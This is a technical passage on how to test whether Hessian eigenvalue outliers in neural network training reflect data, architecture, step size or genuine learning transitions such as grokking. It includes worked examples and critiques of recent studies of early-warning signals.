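In an early control, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun replaced the MNIST images with random patterns and kept the architecture. The spectrum looked very different both before and after training. This showed that the data matter, but random patterns differ from digits in mean, variance and class structure all at once. Centring the inputs, whitening them and equalizing the classes in separate runs helps separate the effects of these properties.

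### Normalization

Hidden-layer outputs can have nonzero means even when the inputs are centred. A ReLU neuron that receives standard Gaussian input has an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. If 512 such neurons vary independently, the average outer product of their outputs has one eigenvalue near 82, and the others are 0.34. Under squared loss, this matrix is the Hessian block for the weights from the hidden neurons to each output. The block therefore has an outlier about 240 times as large as its other eigenvalues before training.

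Batch normalization removes this offset by subtracting each neuron's average over the current batch and dividing by its standard deviation. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, added it to networks that lacked it and removed it from networks that had it. The outliers were larger and further from the bulk in the networks without normalization. They suggested that normalization speeds up training by suppressing these outliers.

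The 2019 study compared the largest eigenvalue with the K-th largest, where K is the number of classes, because comparing raw eigenvalues would have been misleading. Doubling the weights that feed a normalized layer leaves the layer's output unchanged but divides the curvature along those weights by four, so the outliers could shrink merely because the weights had grown. The ratio of the two eigenvalues does not change when all the weights and their curvatures scale together.

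Papyan later explained the result in terms of class means. The largest outliers come from the product of the mean of the hidden features over all examples and the mean backpropagated error for each class. Subtracting the feature mean shrinks this product and moves the outliers back towards the bulk. Papyan adds that the subtraction does not remove the outliers completely, and that the class means still separate from the noise in deeper layers. So if an outlier shrinks after normalization, its size depended on the feature mean, but the network may still have learned the class it corresponds to.

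### Symmetry

Clusters and outliers also occur in networks with a dozen weights and with unlimited data, where a bulk of eigenvalues caused by noise cannot explain them. Arjevani traces them to a nearby symmetric configuration, which might be the same network without some of its biases, or the same clusters of data with their centres moved to right angles to each other. Symmetry forces groups of eigenvalues to be equal in that configuration, and these groups split in the actual one.

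One of Arjevani's examples uses two Gaussian clusters in the plane with variance 1, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The best possible classifier assigns log-odds of 2(x₁ + x₂) to the first cluster. A three-layer ReLU network with two neurons in each hidden layer, two outputs and no biases can compute this with two mirror-image paths, one active when x₁ + x₂ is positive and the other when it is negative. Each path has five weights: two from the inputs, one between the hidden layers and two to the outputs. The other two of the network's 12 weights connect the paths and have no effect at this solution.

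A small change to the weights of the first path changes the log-odds by As + Bt wherever s is positive. Here A combines the five weight changes with coefficients 1, 1, 2, 1 and −1, and B is the difference between the two input-weight changes. The errors of the best classifier average to zero at every input, so only the Gauss–Newton part remains, and the curvature is the average of p(1 − p)(As + Bt)², where p is the predicted probability. Since t is independent of s and has mean zero, the cross term vanishes. This leaves

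c₁A² + c₂B²,

where c₁ and c₂ are the averages of p(1 − p)s² and p(1 − p)t², with examples outside the path counted as zero. The squares of the coefficients sum to 8 for A and 2 for B, so the eigenvalues are 8c₁ ≈ 0.21 and 2c₂ ≈ 0.12. The mirror-image path has the same two. The whole spectrum therefore consists of 0.21 twice, 0.12 twice and eight zeros.

Adding a bias, initially zero, to each output couples the two paths, because the biases affect the log-odds on both. The nonzero eigenvalues become 0.29, 0.21, 0.12 (twice) and 0.03. The top pair splits into two outliers, and the largest eigenvalue rises by 40%, although neither the data nor the network's output has changed. The leading pair splits the same way in Arjevani's full version, which has biases in every layer. This accounts for the two isolated eigenvalues that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun observed.

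The same mechanism can make the number of outliers grow with the number of classes. Arjevani considered 15 Gaussian clusters with random centres. If the centres are instead placed at right angles to each other, one eigenvalue occurs 14 times. Moving them back to their random positions splits this eigenvalue into 14 outliers. The symmetry helps explain why these outliers have similar curvatures. Class means explain their directions but account less well for that similarity. Arjevani also found a regression problem with a single output in which the number of outliers grows with the input dimension, so the number of outliers does not always depend on the number of classes.

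To test for this cause, one can change the weights or their coordinates without changing the function the network computes. For example, one can add an output bias of zero, or double the weights into a ReLU neuron and halve the weights out of it. In the two-weight network with output w₁w₂, the solutions (1, 1) and (2, ½) compute the same output, but their sharpness is 2 and 4.25. The size of an eigenvalue, and even whether it is an outlier, can therefore depend on which weights represent the function. Its sign is more reliable, because this kind of rescaling preserves the number of negative eigenvalues.

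### Step size

The optimizer can also determine where the top eigenvalue ends up. Near a minimum, a gradient step of size η multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. The displacement shrinks if λ is between 0 and 2/η, but changes sign at every step and grows if λ is above 2/η.

With η = 0.01, the limit 2/η is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step multiplies the displacement by −0.5, so it quickly dies out. At 190 the factor is −0.9, and at 210 it is −1.1, which makes the displacement almost 11 times larger after 25 steps. On an exactly quadratic loss, the displacement would grow without bound. In a network, the curvature changes as the weights move, and the oscillation can move them to a region of lower curvature.

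In the two-weight network, for example, the solutions are all the pairs with w₁w₂ = 1, and the sharpness at each is w₁² + w₂². With η = 0.01, gradient descent can settle at (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is about 100, below the limit of 2/η = 200. At (15, 1/15) the sharpness is about 225, so any small error oscillates and grows. If r is the current error, w₁w₂ − 1, each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²r². The oscillation therefore brings the two weights closer in size, which lowers the sharpness of the solutions within reach. The network ends at a different sharpness but computes the same output. Singh and colleagues cite a related 2025 proof by Ghosh and colleagues that, in deep matrix factorization, gradient descent operating at this limit balances the singular values of the layers.

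In real networks, the sharpness often rises to the limit by itself. Researchers call this rise progressive sharpening and the regime that follows it the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues described the regime in 2021 for gradient descent on the full training set with a fixed step size η. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) recount in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* that the largest eigenvalue often oscillated around 2/η, and frequently exceeded it, while the loss kept falling.

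Singh and colleagues relate the rise to the size of the weights. For a two-layer linear network on whitened inputs, the sum of the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues is a weighted sum of the squared weights. The weights shrink at first, as the output begins to align with the labels, then grow. On CIFAR-10, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues tracked the squared weights. The top eigenvalue may therefore rise simply because the weights are growing, and it may plateau simply because it has reached 2/η.

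Progressive sharpening can also look like an effect of δ. Singh and colleagues report that Cohen's group found that sharpness increased with the number of training examples, whereas the Singh group's formula for balanced solutions does not depend on that number. They attribute the difference to the optimizer and the loss landscape. When δ varies between runs, an increase in the top eigenvalue is therefore poor evidence of a threshold unless a gap opens or the eigenvector begins to correlate with the signal.

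The most direct test of whether the step size limits the sharpness is to halve the step size. If the sharpness levels off near 200 at η = 0.01 and about 400 at η = 0.005, the optimizer set the plateau, but not if it levels off at 150 in both runs. The smaller step needs twice as many steps to cover the same training time, so one should compare the runs at equal values of η times the number of steps. The sharpness limit is 2/η for plain gradient descent and 3.8/η with standard momentum of 0.9, while under Adam the limit applies to the preconditioned Hessian. The limit under Adam may explain why the largest preconditioned eigenvalue in the GPT-style model that Kalra and colleagues followed moved in the opposite direction to the learning rate.

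A second test, which needs no new training run, is to project successive weight updates onto the outlier's eigenvector. At the edge of stability, the projections alternate in sign. Along a negative outlier, each projection is the previous one multiplied by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the eigenvalue. This factor is greater than 1, so the projections keep the same sign and grow steadily. At λ = −1 and η = 0.01, they grow by 1% per step.

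In recent theoretical work, Tuci and colleagues measure instability by the logarithm of the largest factor by which a step can stretch a small displacement. This logarithm is positive if the sharpness exceeds 2/η or if any eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative, so a training run that is unstable by this measure is not necessarily at the edge of stability.

Tuci and colleagues treat the long-run behaviour of training as movement within a bounded set of weights rather than convergence to a point. They prove a bound on the worst generalization error in that set. The bound depends on how much a training step stretches or shrinks displacements in every direction, so it uses the whole spectrum. They also point out that flat minima can generalize badly and sharp ones well, so the size of the top eigenvalue is a weak guide to what a network has learned, even after ruling out the step size as its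 cause.

### Shuffled labels

The controls so far change the network, the inputs or the optimizer. Shuffling the labels leaves all three unchanged and destroys only the relation between inputs and targets.

At a random start, one can shuffle the targets without any training. For example, in the phase-retrieval Hessian with targets cut off at 1, shuffling leaves the distribution of the example weights unchanged, so the bulk doesn't move. But the weights no longer correlate with the inputs' projections on w\*, so the outlier disappears. At ten examples per dimension, the lowest eigenvalue moves from −0.97 to the bulk edge at about −0.77. One can therefore estimate the bulk edge and its random variation by shuffling repeatedly, even when no formula is available. After training, the predictions already depend on the original targets, so one has to train a new network on the shuffled ones.

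Testing whether a classifier's positive outliers depend on the labels always requires retraining. Under cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the labels, so relabelling the examples at fixed weights would not change it. Even retraining on shuffled labels may not remove the outliers, as Gur-Ari and colleagues found with digit data. Arjevani's analysis suggests that this is because labels drawn uniformly at random preserve the symmetry between classes.

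If an outlier still appears after retraining on shuffled labels, its presence is not enough to show that the network has learned a rule that applies to new data. An outlier that disappears is a better candidate for a sign of such a rule, but shuffled labels are also harder to fit, and the larger remaining errors change the Hessian. Comparing checkpoints with the same training loss is fairer.

### Causes and controls

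| Cause | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Input mean or unequal variances | An outlier before training, along the mean or a high-variance direction, whatever the targets | Centre the inputs, then whiten them |
| Unequal class sizes | A top eigenvalue that rises with the share of the largest class | Equalize the classes |
| Mean of the hidden activations | A top outlier that persists with centred inputs but shrinks when the hidden layers are centred | Add or remove normalization, and compare ratios of eigenvalues |
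| Depth | Groups of eigenvalues whose ratio follows the number of layers at any δ | Change the depth, on whitened inputs |
| Broken symmetry | Groups of similar eigenvalues that shift or split while the network's output stays the same | Add a zero bias or rescale the weights without changing the output |
| Step size | Sharpness that levels off near 2/η, with updates that alternate in sign along the top eigenvector | Halve the step size and compare at equal training time |
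| Memorized labels | Outliers that remain when the labels carry no information about the inputs | Retrain on shuffled labels to the same training loss |

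## Testing whether an outlier signals a change in learning

A negative outlier that passes the checks for sampling, architecture and step size may still be unrelated to what the network learns next. In the solvable models, the weights leave a plateau along the outlier's eigenvector, their overlap with the hidden direction grows exponentially, and the test loss falls once that overlap is large enough. Any of these steps could be missing in a real network, so a test has to measure each one.

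### Measuring the change separately

The test needs a specific change in learning and a way to measure it without using the Hessian. In phase retrieval, the natural measure is the overlap with w\*. In modular addition, a network adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after dividing by a fixed number such as 97. There, one could track the periodic (Fourier) components that trained networks use to solve the task.

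The measure also has to involve data outside the training set. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) proves that even complete knowledge of a training run does not, in general, determine whether or when the model generalizes. In Amir's example, a linear model with two weights starts at zero and moves in a straight line towards its solution. Throughout training, the model's output is positive for a test input that points along this line and negative for one that points the opposite way. If the correct label is positive for both, the model is always right on the first and always wrong on the second. The Hessian of the training loss is the same whichever input is used for testing.

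A continuous measure such as squared error is better than accuracy for this test, because accuracy can make a gradual change look sudden. Amir constructs runs in which test accuracy climbs from 0 to 1 in a vanishingly short time while the expected squared error on new data barely changes. This happens when the outputs for many examples cross the decision boundary at almost the same time.

### Fixing the criterion before looking

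With enough checkpoints, some eigenvalue will look isolated by chance. If each checkpoint independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm from noise, a run with 100 checkpoints has a 63% chance of at least one. Researchers should therefore define what counts as the appearance of an outlier before the runs start. For example, they could require three consecutive checkpoints at which the lowest eigenvalue is negative and the gap above it is at least five times the median of the next ten gaps.

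At each checkpoint, one should record the eigenvalue, the gap and the eigenvector. The eigenvector allows a much stricter test than the eigenvalue alone. If the network leaves the plateau along the eigenvector, the change in its weights during the escape should have a large cosine with the eigenvector measured beforehand. A random direction among 290,000 weights would have a cosine of about 0.002 with that eigenvector.

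An outlier's appearance before a change in learning is weak evidence that it signals the change. In grokking, training accuracy by definition reaches 100% before test accuracy rises, but reaching 100% does not predict when or whether the rise will come. Many other quantities change early in training and would also precede the rise.

The solvable models also predict how long the escape should take. With a step size of 0.5 and an outlier at −0.05, each step of gradient descent multiplies the overlap by 1.025, so the overlap takes about 173 steps to grow from 0.014 to 1. If the network takes 2,000 steps, either the curvature changed along the way or the outlier was not responsible. Another check is to compare runs that differ only in their random seed. Those with an earlier or more negative outlier should learn sooner.

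### Including runs that never learn

Measuring how often an outlier gives a false alarm requires runs that fail to learn as well as runs that succeed. Suppose half of all runs learn, and an outlier appears in 95% of the runs that learn and 50% of the runs that don't. A run with an outlier then has only a 66% chance of learning.

The failed runs should differ from the successful ones as little as possible. Removing weight decay often prevents grokking, but it also changes the size of the weights and therefore the curvature. A harder task with the same optimizer settings, or a sample ratio δ just below the threshold, gives a better comparison. A few failed runs are not enough, because even if six produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level.

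Repeating the experiment at several sizes shows whether the gap persists and whether the threshold moves, as it did in phase retrieval. Agreement across a narrow range of sizes is not enough to establish the threshold in the limit of large size.

### Intervening on the eigenvector's direction

The most direct experiment removes the component of every update along the outlier's eigenvector, recomputing the eigenvector as it changes during training. If this stops or slows learning, and removing a random direction has no effect, then learning at the usual time depends on the outlier's direction. If learning continues, the outlier may still have been informative, because each neuron in a wide network can have its own informative outlier, and the network may leave the plateau along one of the others.

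Another test is to push the weights along the eigenvector. In the example above, raising the overlap from 0.014 to 0.14 this way should save about 93 of the 173 steps. In a large problem, a random push of the same length should save almost none.

Comparison with random pushes is essential early in training, when a push along an eigenvector could alter the run simply because any push would. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same starting weights and the same sequence of batches, and changed the weights of one by an amount of size 10⁻⁷. In one network, VGG-16, changes made before about step 2,500 led to clearly different final classifiers, while later changes had much less effect.

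These experiments show whether movement along a direction matters, but they do not show that the negative eigenvalue causes the learning. The same direction might matter even if the loss were flat along it.

### A curvature signal before grokking

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026) reports the most extensive experiments on curvature before grokking. Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights, each on one of six arithmetic operations modulo 97, using half of all possible number pairs and three seeds per operation. With a weight decay of 1.0, the networks learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b², reaching 90% test accuracy after roughly 1,900 to 3,400 steps. They never exceeded 78% on a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab, which makes these two operations good controls.

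Xu did not measure Hessian eigenvalues in this study. The curvature measure is the commutator defect, which indicates how much the order of two gradient steps matters. From the same weights, one takes a step on batch A and then on batch B, and repeats this in the opposite order. If w_AB and w_BA are the two end points, the defect is

D = |w_AB − w_BA| / (|ηg_A| |ηg_B|),

where g_A and g_B are the two gradients at the starting weights. For small steps,

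D ≈ |H_B g_A − H_A g_B| / (|g_A| |g_B|),

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the two batches. If the loss has no curvature, the order makes no difference and D is zero.

A large defect does not imply large curvature, however. For a single weight w with batch losses ½λ(w − a)² and ½λ(w + a)², the defect at w = 0 is exactly 2/a for any nonzero curvature λ, positive or negative. If a falls from 0.1 to 0.01 while λ stays fixed, the gradients shrink tenfold and the defect rises from 20 to 200. The defect can therefore rise because gradients shrink as the network fits its training data. Under cross-entropy, curvature often shrinks along with the gradients, so this effect may not explain the whole rise, but the gradient norms must be recorded to find out.

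Xu defined the onset as the first step at which the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. In all 12 successful runs, the onset came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. On the two operations that the networks never learned, the defect still rose 30- to 50-fold, well above the tenfold requirement. In the successful runs it eventually rose at least 500-fold. The eventual increase separates the two groups completely, but their curves overlap early in training. Xu therefore concludes that the defect can detect a reorganization of the loss landscape but cannot predict whether the network will generalize.

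### Does an earlier onset mean earlier learning?

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) extended the measurements to two other tasks. SCAN requires a network to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and the Dyck task requires it to output the nesting depth at each position in a string of parentheses. The onset came before grokking in all 11 SCAN runs and all 14 Dyck runs included in the analysis.

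Across learning rates, the lead time scaled as a power of the grokking time, with exponents of 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck, compared with 1.27 for arithmetic. Xu interprets this as a common law of grokking. But the lead time is the grokking time minus the onset time, so the two would be related even if the onset carried no information. If the onset always came at step 1,000, runs that grokked at steps 2,000 and 100,000 would have leads of 1,000 and 99,000 steps, which gives an exponent of 1.17. The SCAN data are close to this case, since the onset varied only between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came between steps 1,700 and 115,000.

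Comparing seeds at the same learning rate is more informative. On Dyck at a rate of 10⁻³, the onset came at step 200 for all three seeds, but they grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At 10⁻⁴, the seed with the earliest onset (step 1,000) grokked last, at step 44,000, and the seed with the latest onset (step 13,500) grokked first, at step 29,000. Three seeds per setting are too few to rule out a relation, but an earlier onset did not predict earlier grokking in these runs.

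An onset at step 200 is also a problem for the criterion because it falls within the baseline period. Xu took measurements at least 100 steps apart and used the first three to set the baseline. For these runs, the criterion detects a change close to the start of training, long before the network generalizes.

### What Xu's interventions tested

In the arithmetic study, Xu also tested whether grokking needs movement outside the main directions of training. These were 16 directions that captured most of the movement of the attention weights in an earlier run. From step 500 on, Xu weakened the component of the gradient orthogonal to these directions. Removing 75% of it delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs.

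Complete removal does not show that the particular path matters, because keeping only 16 random directions also prevented grokking. The evidence for the path comes from partial removal, where random directions made a difference of less than 50 steps. But this random control leaves training almost unchanged whichever directions matter. Sixteen random directions contain only about 0.006% of the gradient's squared length, so weakening everything else shrinks almost the whole gradient by the same factor. Adam's divisors also shrink by that factor, which cancels the effect. A fairer control would keep 16 directions that contain as much of the gradient as the main path does.

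Xu repeatedly pushed the weights along the difference w_AB − w_BA to test whether a larger defect would speed up grokking. All 27 runs, including controls with random pushes, generalized around step 3,200.

On the other tasks, Xu reports that such boosting did help. On Dyck, a single large push roughly halved the time to grokking, from 2,900 to 1,500 steps, which was faster than any of the three ordinary runs at that learning rate. On SCAN, a large push prevented grokking, but repeated mild noise reportedly sped it up by 32%, to about 8,500 steps. However, ordinary runs at the same learning rate grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200 in the same paper's learning-rate sweep. The reported SCAN speed-up is therefore poor evidence of an effect, because it is within the variation between sets of runs.

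None of these experiments tested an outlier's eigenvector. The main path came from the movement of the weights, and the pushes followed differences between gradient steps. Neither has to match a direction of negative curvature.

### Negative eigenvalues with and without grokking

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, measured the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian. A single two-layer transformer with just over 300,000 weights learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 together. A second set of experiments added x² + y² as a third task. With two tasks, the averages over three seeds were as follows.

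| Weight decay | Lowest eigenvalue | Step at which addition grokked |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −63 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | −36 | 16,300 |
| 0.1 | −17 | 98,000 |
| 0 | −50 | not within the training budget |

With three tasks, the lowest eigenvalue reached −10 to −19 at a weight decay of 1.0, and −1.5 to −4.3 at 0.1. Among networks trained with weight decay, higher values went with deeper negative curvature and faster grokking. Networks trained without it had deeper negative curvature than those at 0.5 or 0.1, but did not grok. Negative curvature is therefore not enough for grokking, and its depth does not distinguish the runs that grokked from those that did not.

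Even the pattern among the successful runs may have another cause. Curvature along the weights that feed a normalized layer grows as those weights shrink, so weight decay could make a negative eigenvalue more negative without changing what the network is learning. But this would not explain the eigenvalue of −50 found without weight decay.

The measurements do not show whether any of these eigenvalues was an outlier. Determining that would require at least the next few eigenvalues, since the lowest one could be the edge of a wide bulk. In the phase-retrieval example, the most negative eigenvalue occurred at the sample ratio with no outlier. Xu used power iteration on −H, which finds the lowest eigenvalue only if it is larger in absolute value than every positive one. Lanczos iteration does not have this restriction.

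Xu also compared the two tasks within the same network. In two of three seeds, the task with the deeper negative curvature partway through training grokked first. Random guessing would do at least that well half the time. Multiplication grokked first in all three seeds, so always predicting multiplication would have been more accurate than using the eigenvalues.

The number of independent runs also matters when judging the defect in this study. Xu counts 27 cases in which the defect's onset came before one of three tasks grokked, and calculates a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁹ of this happening by chance. But the 27 cases come from nine networks, each with one defect curve shared by three tasks. Counting each network once gives a probability of 0.002.

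Finally, Xu removed part of the gradient orthogonal to the main path in the two-task network. Removing 7% delayed grokking from about step 14,000 to step 42,600, and removing 10%, 15% or 25% prevented it within 50,000 steps. With 50% removed, however, the network grokked at about step 36,900. Xu suggests that it found another route. The failures could also be long delays, since the experiment used only one seed and the runs ended only 7,400 steps after the slowest success.

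### The top eigenvalue against the whole spectrum

In experiments by Tuci and colleagues, the top of the spectrum predicted generalization poorly. They compared it with the sharpness dimension, a measure that uses the whole spectrum. To compute this measure, one takes the logarithm of the factor by which a training step stretches or shrinks a small displacement in each direction, averages it over batches, and sorts the averages from largest to smallest. The sharpness dimension is roughly the number of averages one can add in that order before the sum turns negative, plus a fraction for the one that would make it negative.

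Suppose the values are 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. The first three add up to 0.1, and adding the fourth would make the sum negative, so the dimension is 3 + 0.1/0.4 = 3.25. If the values are 0.3, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, the dimension is 1 + 0.3/0.4 = 1.75. The top value is the same in both cases, but displacements shrink faster in two directions in the second.

In small networks trained on MNIST with 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the largest Hessian eigenvalue alone had a weak negative correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy, while the sharpness dimension had a clearly positive one. When GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, was trained with AdamW, the largest eigenvalue had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss, so sharper solutions tended to generalize better. The sharpness dimension again had the more consistent positive correlation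 across optimizers.

These comparisons concern how well different runs generalize at the end of training, not when a network learns something new. Tuci and colleagues also followed the measures through grokking on modular addition, at 100 checkpoints per run. The sharpness dimension tracked the gap between training and test performance about as well as the alternatives or better, while the largest eigenvalue was less reliable across settings. But any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate across its checkpoints, so such a correlation is weak evidence.

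The sharpness dimension also gives no direction to test. Many eigenvalues are near zero and cause almost no stretching or shrinking, so each adds almost a full unit to the dimension. A single outlier therefore has little effect on the total.

### Outliers in the weight matrices

Instead of the Hessian, one can look for outliers in the weight matrices themselves, which requires no data. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solve a model in which this kind of outlier appears during training. A linear "student" network with weight matrix W learns from a "teacher" whose matrix W\* has rank one. With unlimited data and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, a gradient step of size ε gives

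W ← (1 − ε)W + εW\*.

Each step shrinks the random starting weights and adds a little of the teacher. The bulk of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ therefore contracts while the teacher's part grows, and eventually an eigenvalue leaves the bulk in a BBP transition. If the teacher's singular value is 1, W is square and its starting entries have variance 1/width, the eigenvalue leaves once (1 − ε)ᵗ falls below ½, which is at step 7 for ε = 0.1.

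Learning does not change abruptly at that moment. The excess loss falls by 19% at every step, both before and after the transition, and by step 7 the student has already learned 52% of the teacher. All eigenvalues of the loss Hessian equal 1 throughout training, so it never has an outlier. The weight-matrix outlier in this model shows what the network has already learned. A negative Hessian outlier, by contrast, can show where training may go next.

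Weight-matrix outliers can also be spurious. When the step size is too large, Park and colleagues find isolated eigenvalues whose eigenvectors do not align with the teacher. As with Hessian outliers, one has to check the eigenvector's direction as well as the eigenvalue's gap from the rest of the spectrum.

### The spectrum of recent updates

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) proposes a signal based on recent weight updates. The method stores the last ten or so updates and computes their singular values, which show how many distinct directions the updates have used. This requires only the inner products between the stored updates, so it takes much less computation than measuring the Hessian.

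The signal is a fall in the gap between the second and third squared singular values. It appeared before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and in only one of 24 without it. This comparison alone cannot separate grokking from the effects of weight decay. The multi-task study provides a better control because its networks failed to learn two arithmetic operations despite weight decay, and the gap did not fall for either one.

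The size of the updates remains a possible confounder. In the multi-task study, Xu reports an average 39-fold fall in the gap. Because the gap uses squared values, updates that became about six times smaller would produce the same fall without any change in their directions. The ratio of the singular values would not be affected by the overall size of the updates.

Xu argues that noise is negligible in these spectra, so the gap is not a BBP transition. Xu compares the observed singular values, the smallest of which are between 12 and 80, with a detection threshold of about 0.2 to 1.5. But Adam can move every weight by about the learning rate at each step, even when the gradient is mostly noise. In Xu's example, with 160 million weights and a learning rate of 0.001, independent random moves of that size would give singular values near 12.6. The lowest observed values may therefore be mostly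 noise.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Chen, Lau and colleagues used to study jumps in the Bayesian posterior, provides a measure called the local learning coefficient that can detect structure where the Hessian is zero. It describes how quickly the volume of weights around a minimum whose loss is within ε of that minimum shrinks as ε decreases. If this volume is proportional to ε^c for small ε, up to logarithmic factors, the coefficient is c.

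For a single weight with loss w², the set of weights with loss below ε has a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so the coefficient is ½. For w⁴ the coefficient is ¼, and for w⁶ it is 1/6, although the Hessian at the minimum is zero in both cases. A lower coefficient means a more degenerate minimum, with more ways to change the weights while increasing the loss only slightly. A change in the coefficient during training can indicate that the network has moved to a different kind of solution, even if no eigenvalue crosses a bulk edge.

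Researchers estimate the coefficient by letting the weights wander randomly near a checkpoint and measuring the average rise in loss. This takes many gradient steps per checkpoint, and the result depends on the sampler's settings. The definition also assumes that the weights are at a minimum, so the coefficient is least reliable on a plateau with a negative outlier, which is where that outlier is most useful. On such a plateau, the sampler can drift downhill, and the estimate may even come out negative.

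| Signal | What it detects | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Hessian outlier | A downward direction that training may follow | Dozens of Hessian-vector products on the training set | Misses transitions in which the current state stays stable |
| Commutator defect | Dependence on the order of two batches | Four gradient computations per pair of batches | Ignores the sign of curvature and rises when gradients shrink |
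| Sharpness dimension | The balance of stretching and shrinking over all directions | An estimate of the whole spectrum | Gives no direction to test |
| Weight-matrix outlier | Structure already in the weights | Singular values of each matrix, no data | Can appear after much of the learning |
| Update spectrum | The number of directions in recent updates | Storing about ten updates | Depends on update size and noise |
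| Local learning coefficient | The degeneracy of a minimum | A sampling run at each checkpoint | Unreliable away from a minimum |

### Abrupt changes in language models

The formation of induction heads would be a good test case for Hessian outliers in language models. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. Their formation is easy to measure without the Hessian, by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and recording how much better it predicts the second copy. The Hessian measurements on language models described earlier cover whole training runs and do not focus on the appearance of a particular ability.

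One would save closely spaced checkpoints around the change and compute the lowest few eigenvalues and their eigenvectors on a large fixed sample of text. Models with a single attention layer could serve as controls because they normally cannot form induction heads, although they also differ in depth. If an eigenvector appears before the change and is consistent across separate samples of text, removing it from the updates should delay induction more than removing other directions of similar curvature.

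A missing outlier would not rule out a phase transition. Induction heads could form in a first-order transition, which the curvature would not signal in advance. Lavie and colleagues found a first-order transition for softmax attention in a simpler copying task.
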